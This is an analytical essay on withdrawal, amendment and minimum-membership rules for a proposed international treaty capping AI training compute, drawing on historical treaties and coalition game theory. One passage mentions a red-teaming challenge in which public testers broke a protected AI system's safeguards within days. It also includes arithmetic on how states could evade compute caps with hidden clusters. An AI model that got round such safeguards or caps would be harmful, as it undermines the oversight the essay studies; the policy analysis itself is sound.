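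The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States, which had accused Russia since 2014 of breaking the treaty, gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. On 18 August the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. It could prepare for the test before the treaty ended because the treaty banned flight tests and production but allowed research. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either.

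The most recent exits are from the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025. All five border Russia, which never joined, and they said its war against Ukraine had changed their security. The convention required them to explain their reasons in full and wait six months, and the last exit took effect in February 2026.

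Under an unusual rule in the Ottawa Convention, a departing state that is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine, also a party, therefore could not leave while it was at war. In July 2025 it instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention. Several other parties objected that the convention does not allow suspension, but they could not make Ukraine comply.

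The 1949 Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims have a similar rule. It keeps protections in place when civilians and prisoners most need them, but it also gives a nervous government a reason to leave early. Finland could leave in peacetime but would have lost that right if it had waited until an attack. Such a rule in an AI agreement might lead states to give notice at the first sign of a crisis, when the agreement could still have helped to calm it.

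### Article XV of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft has no end date. Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must notify the technical body twelve months in advance. Unlike Miotti's draft, the MIRI draft does not require the party to say what the events were.

Article XV goes further than most exit clauses by requiring the departing state to give up its capacity for dangerous AI during the twelve-month withdrawal period. Corvia must help the technical body and the members of the Executive Council certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI, including any system above the draft's thresholds, after it leaves. It must move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents out of its territory to a location under Council-approved control, or make the chips permanently inoperable. The same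 applies to its advanced chip-making equipment.

Under Article XV, Corvia remains exposed to sabotage, seizure and military strikes under Article XII even after it has left, if credible evidence indicates that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that a state that leaves forgoes the right to AI infrastructure. They want barriers to exit because one country's departure to build superintelligence could lead others to follow.

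They found little precedent for making a state disarm when it withdraws from a treaty. The nearest is probably in supply agreements. American law requires most civilian nuclear cooperation agreements to give the United States the right to demand its material and equipment back if the other country tests a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement. Under those agreements, a supplier reclaims what it provided, but Article XV also covers chips and factories that Corvia built itself.

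### Whether a state could usefully leave

After leaving, Corvia would no longer have to admit inspectors, report its training runs or restrict AI research. It would benefit from this if it left because it believed the inspectors were stealing its companies' secrets. But if it left to train larger models, it would gain nothing, because it would have no chips to train them on.

Corvia would still have some access to AI after withdrawing. The draft lets companies in non-member states rent computing power in member states, under monitoring, so Corvian hospitals and banks could keep using approved models. But Scher and colleagues note that the parties could ban this too, so Corvia's access would depend on the goodwill of the remaining members.

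Corvia can leave the institution, but it still may not do what the institution forbids. Supporters of the draft would say this is the purpose, because if a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, a right to leave and build one makes no more sense than a right to leave a ban on murder. A government that doubts the danger will see an agreement that it can never really leave once it has joined.

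Article XV also treats a former member worse than a state that never joined. If Dunmore stays outside, it faces the embargo on new chips and the threat of attack, but it has not promised to hand over its existing chips, as Corvia would by ratifying. A country with a large stock of chips and some doubts about the agreement therefore has a reason to wait outside. The parties could reduce this incentive by offering members enough in return, such as a reliable supply of chips, or by putting the same pressure on Dunmore to let inspectors monitor its existing clusters.

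### Notice from a state that keeps its chips

Without the duty to give up hardware, twelve months' notice would protect the other members much less than it seems to. Corvia would have to respect the cap until the last day, but it could spend the year hiring researchers, collecting data and building data centres. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within hours of the exit. The United States similarly tested a missile sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended.

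The notice might even help Corvia. If its stock of chips doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, 100,000 chips would become 400,000 over the year. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take about 290 days on the original chips but about 72 on the larger stock. Arden would also have a year to prepare, but if it remained bound by the cap, it could not use that time to train a larger model.

Removing the chips would put a very large project out of reach. If Corvia kept only a hidden cluster of 1,400 chips, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take it about 57 years. It could still exceed the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in three weeks, so Article XV would not prevent small violations.

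The duty must also cover factories. If Corvia surrendered every chip but kept a plant that could make 20,000 H100-equivalents a year, its computing power would grow steadily from zero, and it could complete 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about 2.8 years. Article VI of the MIRI draft addresses this risk even before anyone leaves. The Executive Council must approve each transfer of chip-making equipment between members, after assessing the risk that the buyer will withdraw. It may also limit the total number of AI chips the members make each year, so that no party can stockpile them and then leave.

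### Making a departing state hand over its chips

A government that is about to leave an agreement has little reason to fulfill a burdensome final obligation. For example, when the United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that it paid what it owed for the current year. It left in January 2026 with its dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. Surrendering a national stock of AI chips would be a much greater sacrifice than paying those dues.

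Article XV relies mainly on a departing state's fear of action under Article XII. It has the state acknowledge that its cooperation helps the others avoid using that article. A state that expects an attack on any chips it keeps may prefer to hand them over. The threat would be easier to carry out if the hardware needed other countries' permission to run, but the draft does not require this. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

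The draft requires Corvia to remove its chips during the twelve months, but does not make its exit depend on having done so. Corvia could stall for a year, leave on schedule, and still have the chips. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, it would remain responsible for breaching Article XV, but the cap would no longer bind it.

The parties could close the gap by borrowing from the Ottawa and Geneva rules, which delay a withdrawal until a particular event. Here, that event would be certification that the chips are gone. If Corvia kept its chips, it would stay bound by the cap and open to inspection. But under the draft, the United States and China would presumably both have to agree to the certificate, and either could keep Corvia in the agreement indefinitely by refusing. It would be fairer to have an independent panel decide by a set deadline.

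A schedule would also help. If Corvia had to remove a quarter of its chips every three months, the others would learn after three months whether it meant to comply, and would have nine months left to respond. They could also pay for the chips. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion new, and used ones would cost less. Either is much less than the cost of a war. Payment would reward leaving, but the parties could limit it to the chips' resale value. They could also lease chips to members from the start, so that a state that left would be returning someone else's property.

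None of these devices would do much to constrain the United States or China. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, it would have to send most of the world's AI chips abroad or destroy them, and as a Council member it would have a say in which places were acceptable. It is very hard to imagine an American president doing this because a treaty required it. China could threaten to end its own restraint, and might threaten force, but it could make both threats without Article XV. The article would effectively constrain only countries that the United States and China could coerce anyway.

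### Amendments that the other parties cannot refuse

Exit matters more when a state cannot stop the treaty from changing. Under Article XIV of the MIRI draft, the Executive Council sends proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation, but an amendment takes effect once the Council's own members agree. Other parties may make suggestions, which the Council need not adopt. They may also attend a review conference every three years, but the draft gives the conference no power to block an amendment.

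Suppose Dunmore joins when the draft bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The United States and China could later lower the limit to 10<sup>23</sup>, or give themselves new powers over Dunmore's data centres. Dunmore's parliament would have no vote on either change. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not by default bind a party that has not accepted it, but Dunmore would have given up that protection when it ratified.

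Scher and colleagues defend the high bar for amendments as protection against pressure to weaken the agreement. They say that major revisions need substantial support from the parties, but the text requires only the Council's support. Speed is a better argument for the rule, since a limit on AI would soon be out of date if fifty parliaments had to approve each change.

Dunmore can now protect itself only by leaving, and it would lose its chips if it did. The Council could even amend Article XV to extend the notice period to three years while Dunmore was still deciding. That combination is hard to justify. The conference that wrote the UN Charter in 1945 faced a similar problem, since the Charter lets a large majority amend it and has no exit clause. The conference declared that the UN would not force a member to stay if an amendment changed that member's rights and obligations in a way it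 could not accept. An AI agreement could let the Council adjust technical thresholds quickly but require broader consent for any other change. At a minimum, it should let a party leave under the exit terms that party originally accepted.

### A fixed term and conditions for relaxing the limits

A state that knows when the limits may end has less need for a way to withdraw. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which the parties could safely raise the cap on computing power. The parties would have to agree to those conditions. If they hadn't after five years, they could agree to extend the agreement for two more, or let it end.

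The conditions would have to address loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Finke does not try to write them now, because nobody yet knows what would count as enough progress. He cites an experiment in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have relaxed its limits too soon.

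Other conditions are easier to check but less informative. The parties could agree to raise the cap if AI caused no serious incidents for two years, but safe use of limited models is weak evidence of how a much larger one would behave. A state or company that wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. A fixed date is the easiest condition to check, but it is unrelated to whether the danger has passed.

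Under Finke's proposal, the cap expires on a set date unless the parties decide to extend it. The parties would be less tempted to cheat just before that date than if the end were certain, because they may still extend the cap and go on cooperating. But AI companies that expected the cap to expire would use the last year to prepare, and would lobby their governments not to renew it.

The default favours states that want the agreement to end. Corvia, for example, could end the cap by waiting five years and refusing to agree to anything further. Finke suggests that moving to the next phase could require the approval of only some of the parties, which would remove a single state's veto. By contrast, the limits in the MIRI draft have no end date, and either the United States or China could veto a proposal to relax them, while the other parties would have no vote. A middle course would be to renew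 the cap automatically unless, say, a third of the parties objected.

Five years is also a long time in AI. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a model trained at the cap after five years would match one that takes 243 times as much computation today. Finke accepts that his cap would slow AI rather than stop it. The parties would then negotiate when to relax limits that had already become less effective, unless they had also restricted research on efficiency, as the MIRI draft does.

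Finke would also let a party leave early, in extraordinary circumstances, on only four months' notice. He has in mind a state outside the agreement that buys enough chips to match the leading members and begins to build a data centre. The fastest such centre so far took about four months to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. In a sample of 86 treaties, 28% had notice periods of four months or less. If no outside state could build advanced AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

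His reasoning is about protecting a member from a rival outside the agreement. The remaining members also need protection from the one that leaves, and a longer notice period is better for them. The parties could meet both needs by linking the notice period to the reason for withdrawal. A party could leave after four months' notice if inspectors or several members' intelligence services confirmed that an outside state was building a very large cluster. Withdrawal for any other reason would require twelve months' notice.

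### The argument for easy exit and for hard exit

The table orders seven sets of exit terms roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Treaty or proposal | Notice | Reason required | Duties on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (not in force) | 3 months, then to the start of the next month | None | None |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events, with a statement | None |
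| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events | None proposed |
| INF Treaty (ended 2019) | 6 months | Extraordinary events, with a statement | None |
| Miotti's draft | 6 months | Extraordinary events, with a statement | None |
| Ottawa Convention | 6 months, or until an armed conflict ends | Full explanation | None |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | Extraordinary events, no statement | Give up or disable chips and chip-making equipment |

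Helfer argues that more governments will join a treaty, and accept deeper commitments, if they can leave when it turns out badly, because they cannot know in advance how it will go. Suppose a country sees an 80% chance of gaining 2 units a year from membership for ten years, and a 20% chance of losing 10 units a year over the same period. If it can never leave, its expected result is 16 minus 20, a loss of 4, so it stays out. If it can leave on a year's notice as soon as things go wrong, it loses only 10 in the bad case, and its expected result is 16 minus 2, a gain of 14.

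In at least two cases, a way out seems to have helped bring in states that then stayed for a long time. The constitution of the World Health Organization has no exit clause, and Congress approved US membership in 1948 only on the condition that the country could leave. The United States then stayed for more than 75 years. The negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty replaced a proposed unlimited term with one of 25 years after Italy, West Germany and others objected. In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent. But nobody can be sure that these states would have refused stricter terms.

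There is less evidence that easy exit leads to deeper duties. Helfer counted few exits, which is consistent with that claim, but states may also stay in many treaties because those treaties require very little of them.

The argument for making exit hard concerns what happens after the treaty takes effect. If Corvia can leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, Arden has less reason to make sacrifices that benefit it only over time. Suppose Arden immediately loses 10 by closing its largest AI project and gains 3 a year from mutual restraint. If Corvia has a 30% chance of leaving each year, the restraint lasts about three years and four months on average, and Arden only breaks even. If the chance is 10%, the restraint lasts ten years on average, and Arden has a net gain of 20.

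The League of Nations is the best-known warning about exit rights. Germany, Italy and Japan each used their right to leave it in the 1930s and escaped even its mild penalties. Partly for that reason, the UN Charter has no exit clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 anyway, but it returned the next year, and both sides treated its departure as a temporary absence. Negotiators of security treaties often seem to prefer to omit an exit clause. Helfer cites a 2010 study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau of 142 randomly chosen agreements, in which 60% had an exit clause but more than half of the security agreements did not. Most agreements in the sample had only two parties, however, so the study is a rough guide to a multilateral AI treaty.

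Strict withdrawal terms can also fail by driving states to break the rules instead of leaving. Ukraine stopped applying the landmine ban without waiting for its war to end. If a government has decided that its survival is at stake, a clause that forbids it to leave mostly changes the legal label for what it does next. The other parties may even be worse off, because they get notice of a lawful withdrawal but not of cheating.

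For incident reports and shared testing, easy exit seems clearly better, because a departing state takes little with it and the others lose only its future contributions. For a cap on training, the other members need more than a promise not to leave. They need restrictions on the departing state's hardware. An agreement could let a state withdraw for any reason but keep the cap in force for that state until it no longer had large clusters. Smaller states that depend on imported chips might accept this. The United States and China almost certainly would not, so each would have to plan for the other leaving with its chips intact.

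## Minimum membership to begin and to continue

An AI agreement's continuing minimum is the number or kind of parties it needs to stay in force. It determines whether the agreement still binds the remaining members after a state leaves. This minimum can differ from the entry threshold. A treaty could need ten ratifications to begin and then continue with three members, or it could end for everyone as soon as one member left.

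### Counts, names and shares

The simplest entry threshold is a number of ratifications, such as the five that the Council of Europe's AI convention requires. A count is easy to check, but it does not reflect how much each state matters. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021 after fifty states had ratified it. None of them had nuclear weapons, so the treaty did not oblige any state to give them up.

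A treaty can instead name the states that must ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44, all of which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Thirty years later it was still not in force. After Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China, India and North Korea. Any one of these nine states can block the treaty by doing nothing. Long lists are risky even when most governments are willing. If each of 44 states had a 98% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 41%.

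The test ban's supporters built its monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to reach its threshold. A preparatory commission runs a worldwide network of stations, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. The parties to an AI cap could similarly start registering chips and testing their inspection methods while waiting for the last ratifications.

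The third kind of threshold is a share of whatever the treaty limits. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, with 36.1%, refused to ratify in 2001. This made Russia, with 17.4%, indispensable, because the remaining countries had only 46.5%. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

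Negotiators can also require both specific states and a minimum number of others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could enter into force only after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any forty other signatories had ratified it. A similar rule for an AI cap might require the United States, China and ten or twenty other states.

A high threshold protects the first states to ratify, since they owe nothing until enough others have joined. It also delays the treaty, and during the delay every state remains free to train larger models.

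### When members leave

Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that needed twenty ratifications to start does not end just because it later falls to twelve parties, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) explains this choice. Most multilateral treaties had no provision for membership falling below the number needed for entry into force. The Commission reasoned that this number applies only to entry into force, and that negotiators who wanted it to remain a minimum could easily have said so in the treaty. It also thought it undesirable for a treaty that had needed ten or twenty parties to begin to depend on always keeping that many. If the remaining parties no longer want the treaty, they can agree to end it or leave one by one.

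Some treaties set a minimum membership for staying in force. The United Nations' *Convention on the Political Rights of Women* (1953) needed six parties to begin and lapses if departures leave fewer than six. It lapses only when the departure that brings membership below six takes effect, a year after notice, so the remaining parties would have time to react. The Genocide Convention of 1948 needed twenty parties to begin but lapses only if departures leave fewer than sixteen. Both have well over a hundred parties, so neither minimum has mattered. The International Law Commission also found minimums of five in a customs convention on commercial road vehicles and three in a convention on measuring inland vessels.

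| Treaty | What it needed, or needs, to begin | When too few members would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Political Rights of Women | 6 parties | Below 6 |
| Genocide Convention | 20 parties | Below 16 |
| Nuclear test ban (not in force) | 44 named states | No minimum |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications and two-thirds of consumption | No minimum |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties and 55% of industrialised countries' emissions | No minimum |
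| Washington Naval Treaty (ended 1936) | All 5 signatories | After any one power's notice |

When Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2012, the protocol stayed in force for the other parties, which is the default under the Vienna Convention. The Washington Naval Treaty instead let any member end the treaty for everyone by giving notice, and Japan did so.

### Japan's notice of 1934

The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. All five had to ratify it before it took effect, which took until August 1923. According to the text published by the FCDO, it would run until at least the end of 1936, and any one power could end it for all five by giving at least two years' notice. All five had to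 meet within a year of that notice.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, as the world had long expected, according to *Time*. Saito, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, wrote that his government wanted to abolish the system of ratios between fleets and found it "inadmissible" to keep the treaty in force (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Hull, the American Secretary of State, expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty (*Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*).

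The powers met in London from 9 December 1935 to 26 March 1936, according to the U.S. State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. Japan demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the United States, and walked out in January when they refused. The preamble of the resulting *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* names only the United States, France and Britain. The treaty still limited the size of individual ships and their guns, and required the three to tell one another what they planned to build, but it dropped the limits on each fleet's total tonnage. The Washington treaty expired on 31 December 1936, and Britain began building two new battleships the next day.

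Even without this rule, the treaty would probably not have lasted long among the other four once Japan left. Britain and the United States had accepted their limits partly because Japan accepted a lower one, and they would probably not have kept them while Japan built freely. The rule still looks harsh, because Japan's decision also ended the limits between Britain and the United States, which neither had asked to end, but it at least gave everyone the same end date and two years to prepare for it.

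Some of the naval rules survived. An earlier London treaty, signed in 1930, also expired at the end of 1936, except for its restrictions on submarine attacks on merchant ships, which had no end date. An AI agreement could be split in the same way. If a leading state left, the cap on training might end while the duties to register chips and report incidents continued.

### Barrett's model

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and the book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett studied how many states will join an agreement that no one can enforce. Unlike the game between Arden and Corvia, his model has many states, and each can benefit from the others' restraint without joining.

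Suppose there are ten identical states. When one restrains itself, all ten gain 1, including that state, but it also loses 3.5. No state will restrain itself alone, since its net loss would be 2.5. If all ten do, each gains 10 and loses 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5. The members of an agreement decide together whether restraint is worthwhile for them, and outsiders do not restrain themselves.

Three members would each gain 3 and lose 3.5, so they would not cooperate. Four would each have a net gain of 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cooperating and the leaver would get nothing, so it stays. With five members, each gets 1.5, but one that left would get 4, because the other four would keep cooperating. The agreement therefore settles at four members. The ten states together gain 26 out of a possible 65, and the six outsiders get 4 each, much more than the members' 0.5.

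A minimum of eight members changes this, because if one of the eight leaves, the agreement lapses and all of them get nothing. Each gets 4.5 by staying, so none wants to leave. The two outsiders get 8 each and have no reason to join.

The problem is that after one state leaves, the remaining seven could each still get 3.5 by carrying on, which they would lose by letting the agreement lapse. A state that expects them to sign a new agreement on the same terms would leave and get 7 instead of 4.5. If it thinks they will carry on with probability q, it gains by leaving when 7q is more than 4.5, which means q is above 64%.

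| Continuing minimum | Each member's gain at the minimum | Each remaining member's gain from carrying on after one exit | Leaving pays if the chance of carrying on is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 64% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 72% |

Raising the minimum makes a member more reluctant to risk leaving, but it also gives the remaining members more reason to carry on without it. An automatic lapse helps somewhat, because the remaining members would then have to ratify a new treaty to continue, which in the United States would normally require another two-thirds vote in the Senate. They might also let the agreement lapse deliberately, for fear that forgiving one departure would lead to others.

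After Japan left, Britain, France and the United States carried on with much looser limits. Japan could not count on the others being restrained while it built, but it also did not face the complete absence of limits that the treaty's termination could have brought.

### How people behave in experiments

Experiments partly support the theory. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986), Robyn Dawes and three colleagues gave each member of a seven-person group $5. If enough of them gave it up, every member received $10, including those who had kept their money. In one version, contributors got their $5 back if too few others gave. This refund resembles an entry threshold, under which a state owes nothing until enough others have ratified. The refund made much less difference to contributions than a rule that once enough people had contributed, the rest had to pay too. People apparently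 held back mainly because they hoped others would pay, and an entry threshold does little to discourage that.

Fairness also affects which agreements form. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl let groups of four decide whether to set up an organisation that would make its members contribute. In theory, some players should accept an organisation that benefits them even if others stay outside and free-ride. But most of the organisations that formed included everyone, and players often rejected smaller ones. Governments answer to voters and generals who may also object to free-riding, so four states might refuse the small agreement that Barrett's model predicts, even though they would gain from it.

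Enforcement costs raise the number of members an agreement needs. If each member of the ten-state agreement also had to pay 1 for monitoring, restraint would cost 4.5, and the stable number of members would rise from four to five, because four would no longer break even. David McEvoy and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in *The problem of maintaining compliance within stable coalitions* (2011). When members had to pay for enforcement, their groups provided less of the shared benefit than groups whose members complied automatically. Agreements formed less often, and some members cheated.

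Clear thresholds seem to help people coordinate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten contribute to avoid a shared loss. Most groups succeeded when they knew exactly how much they needed, and hardly any did when the amount was uncertain. Nobody knows how much AI training is too much, but a treaty that specified how many members it needed would at least give governments one clear target.

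These experiments are weak evidence about how a superpower would behave. The players were mostly students with a few dollars at stake, they were usually equal, and none could permanently overtake the others.

### If one of the two Council members leaves

The MIRI draft sets no minimum membership for staying in force, so if the United States left, the agreement would continue for China and everyone else. Scher and colleagues point out that treaties of unlimited duration can end when a departure makes them ineffective, and give the INF Treaty as an example. But that treaty was essentially a bargain between two sides, whereas a multilateral agreement can still bind its members after it has lost its purpose.

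The agreement could also end up under one country's control. If the United States left before the Executive Council had expanded, China would be the Council's only member, and its own opinion would count as the consensus that decisions require. It could then amend the agreement, order challenge inspections in Britain or Japan, decide which penalties to call for, and block any finding against itself. If China left, the United States would have the same powers. Article X of the draft also names both countries as recipients of all the technical body's information, but doesn't state whether a country that leaves keeps this right.

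The other parties could leave too, since the departure of the United States would surely count as an extraordinary event that jeopardised their supreme interests. But each would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender its large clusters. Suppose the United States gives notice on 1 January 2030. If Britain does the same that day, both are free of the cap on 1 January 2031. If Britain gives notice only once the United States has left, it stays capped until 2032. Every member would therefore have a reason to give notice at once, even if it hoped the agreement would survive.

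Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances, would not give parties a faster way out when others withdraw. It applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and parties that wrote a withdrawal clause plainly foresaw that someone might withdraw.

Scher and colleagues expect the Council to grow, and a larger Council would solve part of the problem. The simplest fix is a rule that if either founding member gives notice of withdrawal, the other parties elect enough new members to bring the Council to, say, seven before it leaves. If the United States left, a new Council still could not replace American restraint, so the parties would also have to decide what happens to the cap.

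### Testing the rules against shares of computing power

The shares given by The Korea Times, roughly 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the EU, leave about 5% for everyone else. They match the figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025). That paper's data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the true shares may be quite different. It also counted machines by location rather than by owner, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia are not included in China's share.

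Given these figures, a minimum of twenty states is nearly useless for a cap on training. Twenty EU members could bring the agreement into force with less than 5% of the world's computing power. If the United States joined and later left, it would take three-quarters of the world's computing power with it, but the number of members would fall by only one.

A share seems better, but its level determines which states are indispensable. A state is indispensable only if all the others together fall short of the threshold. The states other than the United States have 25% in total, and those other than China have 85%. At Montreal's two-thirds, the United States is therefore the only state the agreement needs, and it could start or continue without China. A threshold above 85% would make China indispensable too, and the two countries could meet it by themselves if it were no higher than 90%.

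The table shows whether each rule would keep an agreement going if every state belonged except those named.

| Continuing minimum | Without the United States | Without China | With only the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 states | Continues | Continues | Lapses |
| Two-thirds of computing power | Lapses | Continues | Continues |
| 86% of computing power | Lapses | Lapses | Continues |
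| The United States and China by name | Lapses | Lapses | Continues |

The 86% rule and the named-states rule give the same results today but would soon differ. If China's share fell from 15% to 10%, the other states would have 90% and could meet the 86% rule without China. The members' share can also fall below the minimum without anyone leaving. Suppose the members have 95% of the world's computing power and stop adding chips, while the outsiders double theirs every six months. After a year the members' share would be down to 83%, and the agreement would lapse just when it was needed to contain a growing rival.

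Fixing the shares at a base year, as the Montreal and Kyoto protocols did, would prevent this. It would also stop members from building data centres just to gain bargaining power. But the industry is growing so fast that 2026 shares would soon be out of date. Governments would also have to agree on the figures before inspectors had counted anything, and each would have a reason to argue for a figure that made its membership indispensable.

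Naming the two states is simpler and needs no statistics, but it gives each of them a veto over the start of the agreement and a way to end it for everyone, as Japan had. A weight based on computing power also misses countries that matter for other reasons. The Netherlands has a small share of the world's AI chips but makes chipmaking machines that nobody else can supply. If the agreement depends on controlling chip production, its entry rule should also name the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and the agreement would need a separate arrangement for Taiwan.

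Requiring particular named states to be members also deals better with the weakness in Barrett's model, that the remaining members might carry on after one leaves. Suppose each state's restraint benefits every state in proportion to its share, so that American restraint is worth 7.5 to each state, Chinese restraint 1.5, EU restraint 0.5, and the restraint of all other states together 0.5. Complying reduces China's payoff by 3.5. With everyone in, China gains 6.5 overall. If the EU leaves, China still gains 6 and would carry on. If the United States leaves, China loses 1 by complying, so it would let the cap lapse. The threat to end the agreement is therefore believable when a state as important as the United States leaves, and much less believable when a small one does.

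By the same calculation, the United States would still gain 5 by continuing the agreement without China. This is hard to believe, because shares of computing power roughly measure how much danger each country adds now and leave out the fear of being overtaken. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would catch up with a paused United States in about six months, so Washington would probably treat a Chinese exit as the end of the agreement too.

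A workable rule might therefore require the United States, China, the main chip-making countries and perhaps ten others to join before the agreement takes effect. If the United States or China gave notice of withdrawal, the cap would lapse on the day that country left unless the remaining parties voted to keep it, and the rest of the agreement would continue. The other parties would then not need to rush to give notice themselves. The drawback is that a government that wanted to race could present its exit as a release for everyone, but without such a rule it could race while its rivals stayed bound.

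### A coalition without everyone

None of these rules requires every state to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which includes Scher and colleagues, argues that an agreement can work without some states if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

The argument depends mostly on how few companies make the hardware. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors, in only a couple of plants, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the fast memory the chips need. China is trying to copy each step, but progress is slow. The team thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all belonged to the coalition, it would be virtually impossible for any outside country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

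Outsiders would have to rely on the chips they already owned, which wear out and become obsolete. They could not secretly rent the members' chips, because members would monitor how their own data centres were used. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere. They would find safer work for former AI researchers so that outsiders had to pay more to hire them.

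The team would also make membership attractive by offering access to the coalition's computing power for approved uses and help with costs for poorer countries. In the ten-state model, a state that joins gives up 3.5 and gains only 1 from its own restraint. If members also receive a benefit worth more than 2.5 that non-members don't get, a state always does better by joining, and the stable number of members rises from four to ten. Many countries would need much less than this because they have no large AI projects to give up, but the coalition most needs the states with the most to lose by joining.

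Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in other potential AI developers or suppress their work, provided it was very worried about superintelligence. Their argument depends heavily on that condition, because a mildly worried coalition might tolerate a friendly outsider with a large data centre, as governments have tolerated some nuclear programs.

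### What the holdouts could still do

The MIRI team raises many of the objections itself, the most serious being that one careless project outside the agreement could cancel the benefit of everyone else's caution. The team wants at least as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has joined. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal, and all four have nuclear weapons. The world has so far survived having four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty, but four countries with large AI projects outside an AI agreement would be far too many if a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

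A high share inside the coalition can also be misleading. Suppose the world has ten million H100-equivalents and the coalition controls 99% of them. The remaining 1% is 100,000 chips, and a country that had them all could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about 290 days. To keep outsiders from doing even 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, the coalition would have to leave all outsiders combined with fewer than about 8,000 chips. The number of chips outside is therefore a better guide to whether the agreement is working than the share inside. The team accepts that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips must join, and would put economic pressure on any that refused.

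Outsiders may also learn to build their own chips. This would take a newcomer many years, and a chip factory is hard to hide. But a holdout does not need the best chips. If its chips were a fifth as fast as an H100, 40,000 of them would do the work of 8,000 H100s, though they would use more electricity and be easier to find. The objection is much stronger if China is the holdout, because China already makes AI chips. The claim that outsiders could not build competitive hardware therefore assumes that China is a member.

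Improvements in training efficiency are harder to counter. Suppose an outside country under an embargo loses a fifth of its chips each year and can't replace them. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, the country's effective computing power still grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, or about 80 in five years. An embargo alone would reduce that power only if the computation needed fell by less than a factor of 1.25 a year.

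The MIRI team replies that a country with little computing power would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. Recent progress has come from thousands of researchers with enormous numbers of chips, and most of these researchers work in countries that would have to join. If the ban on their research cut the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the outside country's capability would grow only about 2.5 times in five years. So the coalition needs the research ban at least as much as the embargo. But a few people with a laptop can work on a new idea for training, and inspectors would find them far harder to locate than a data centre.

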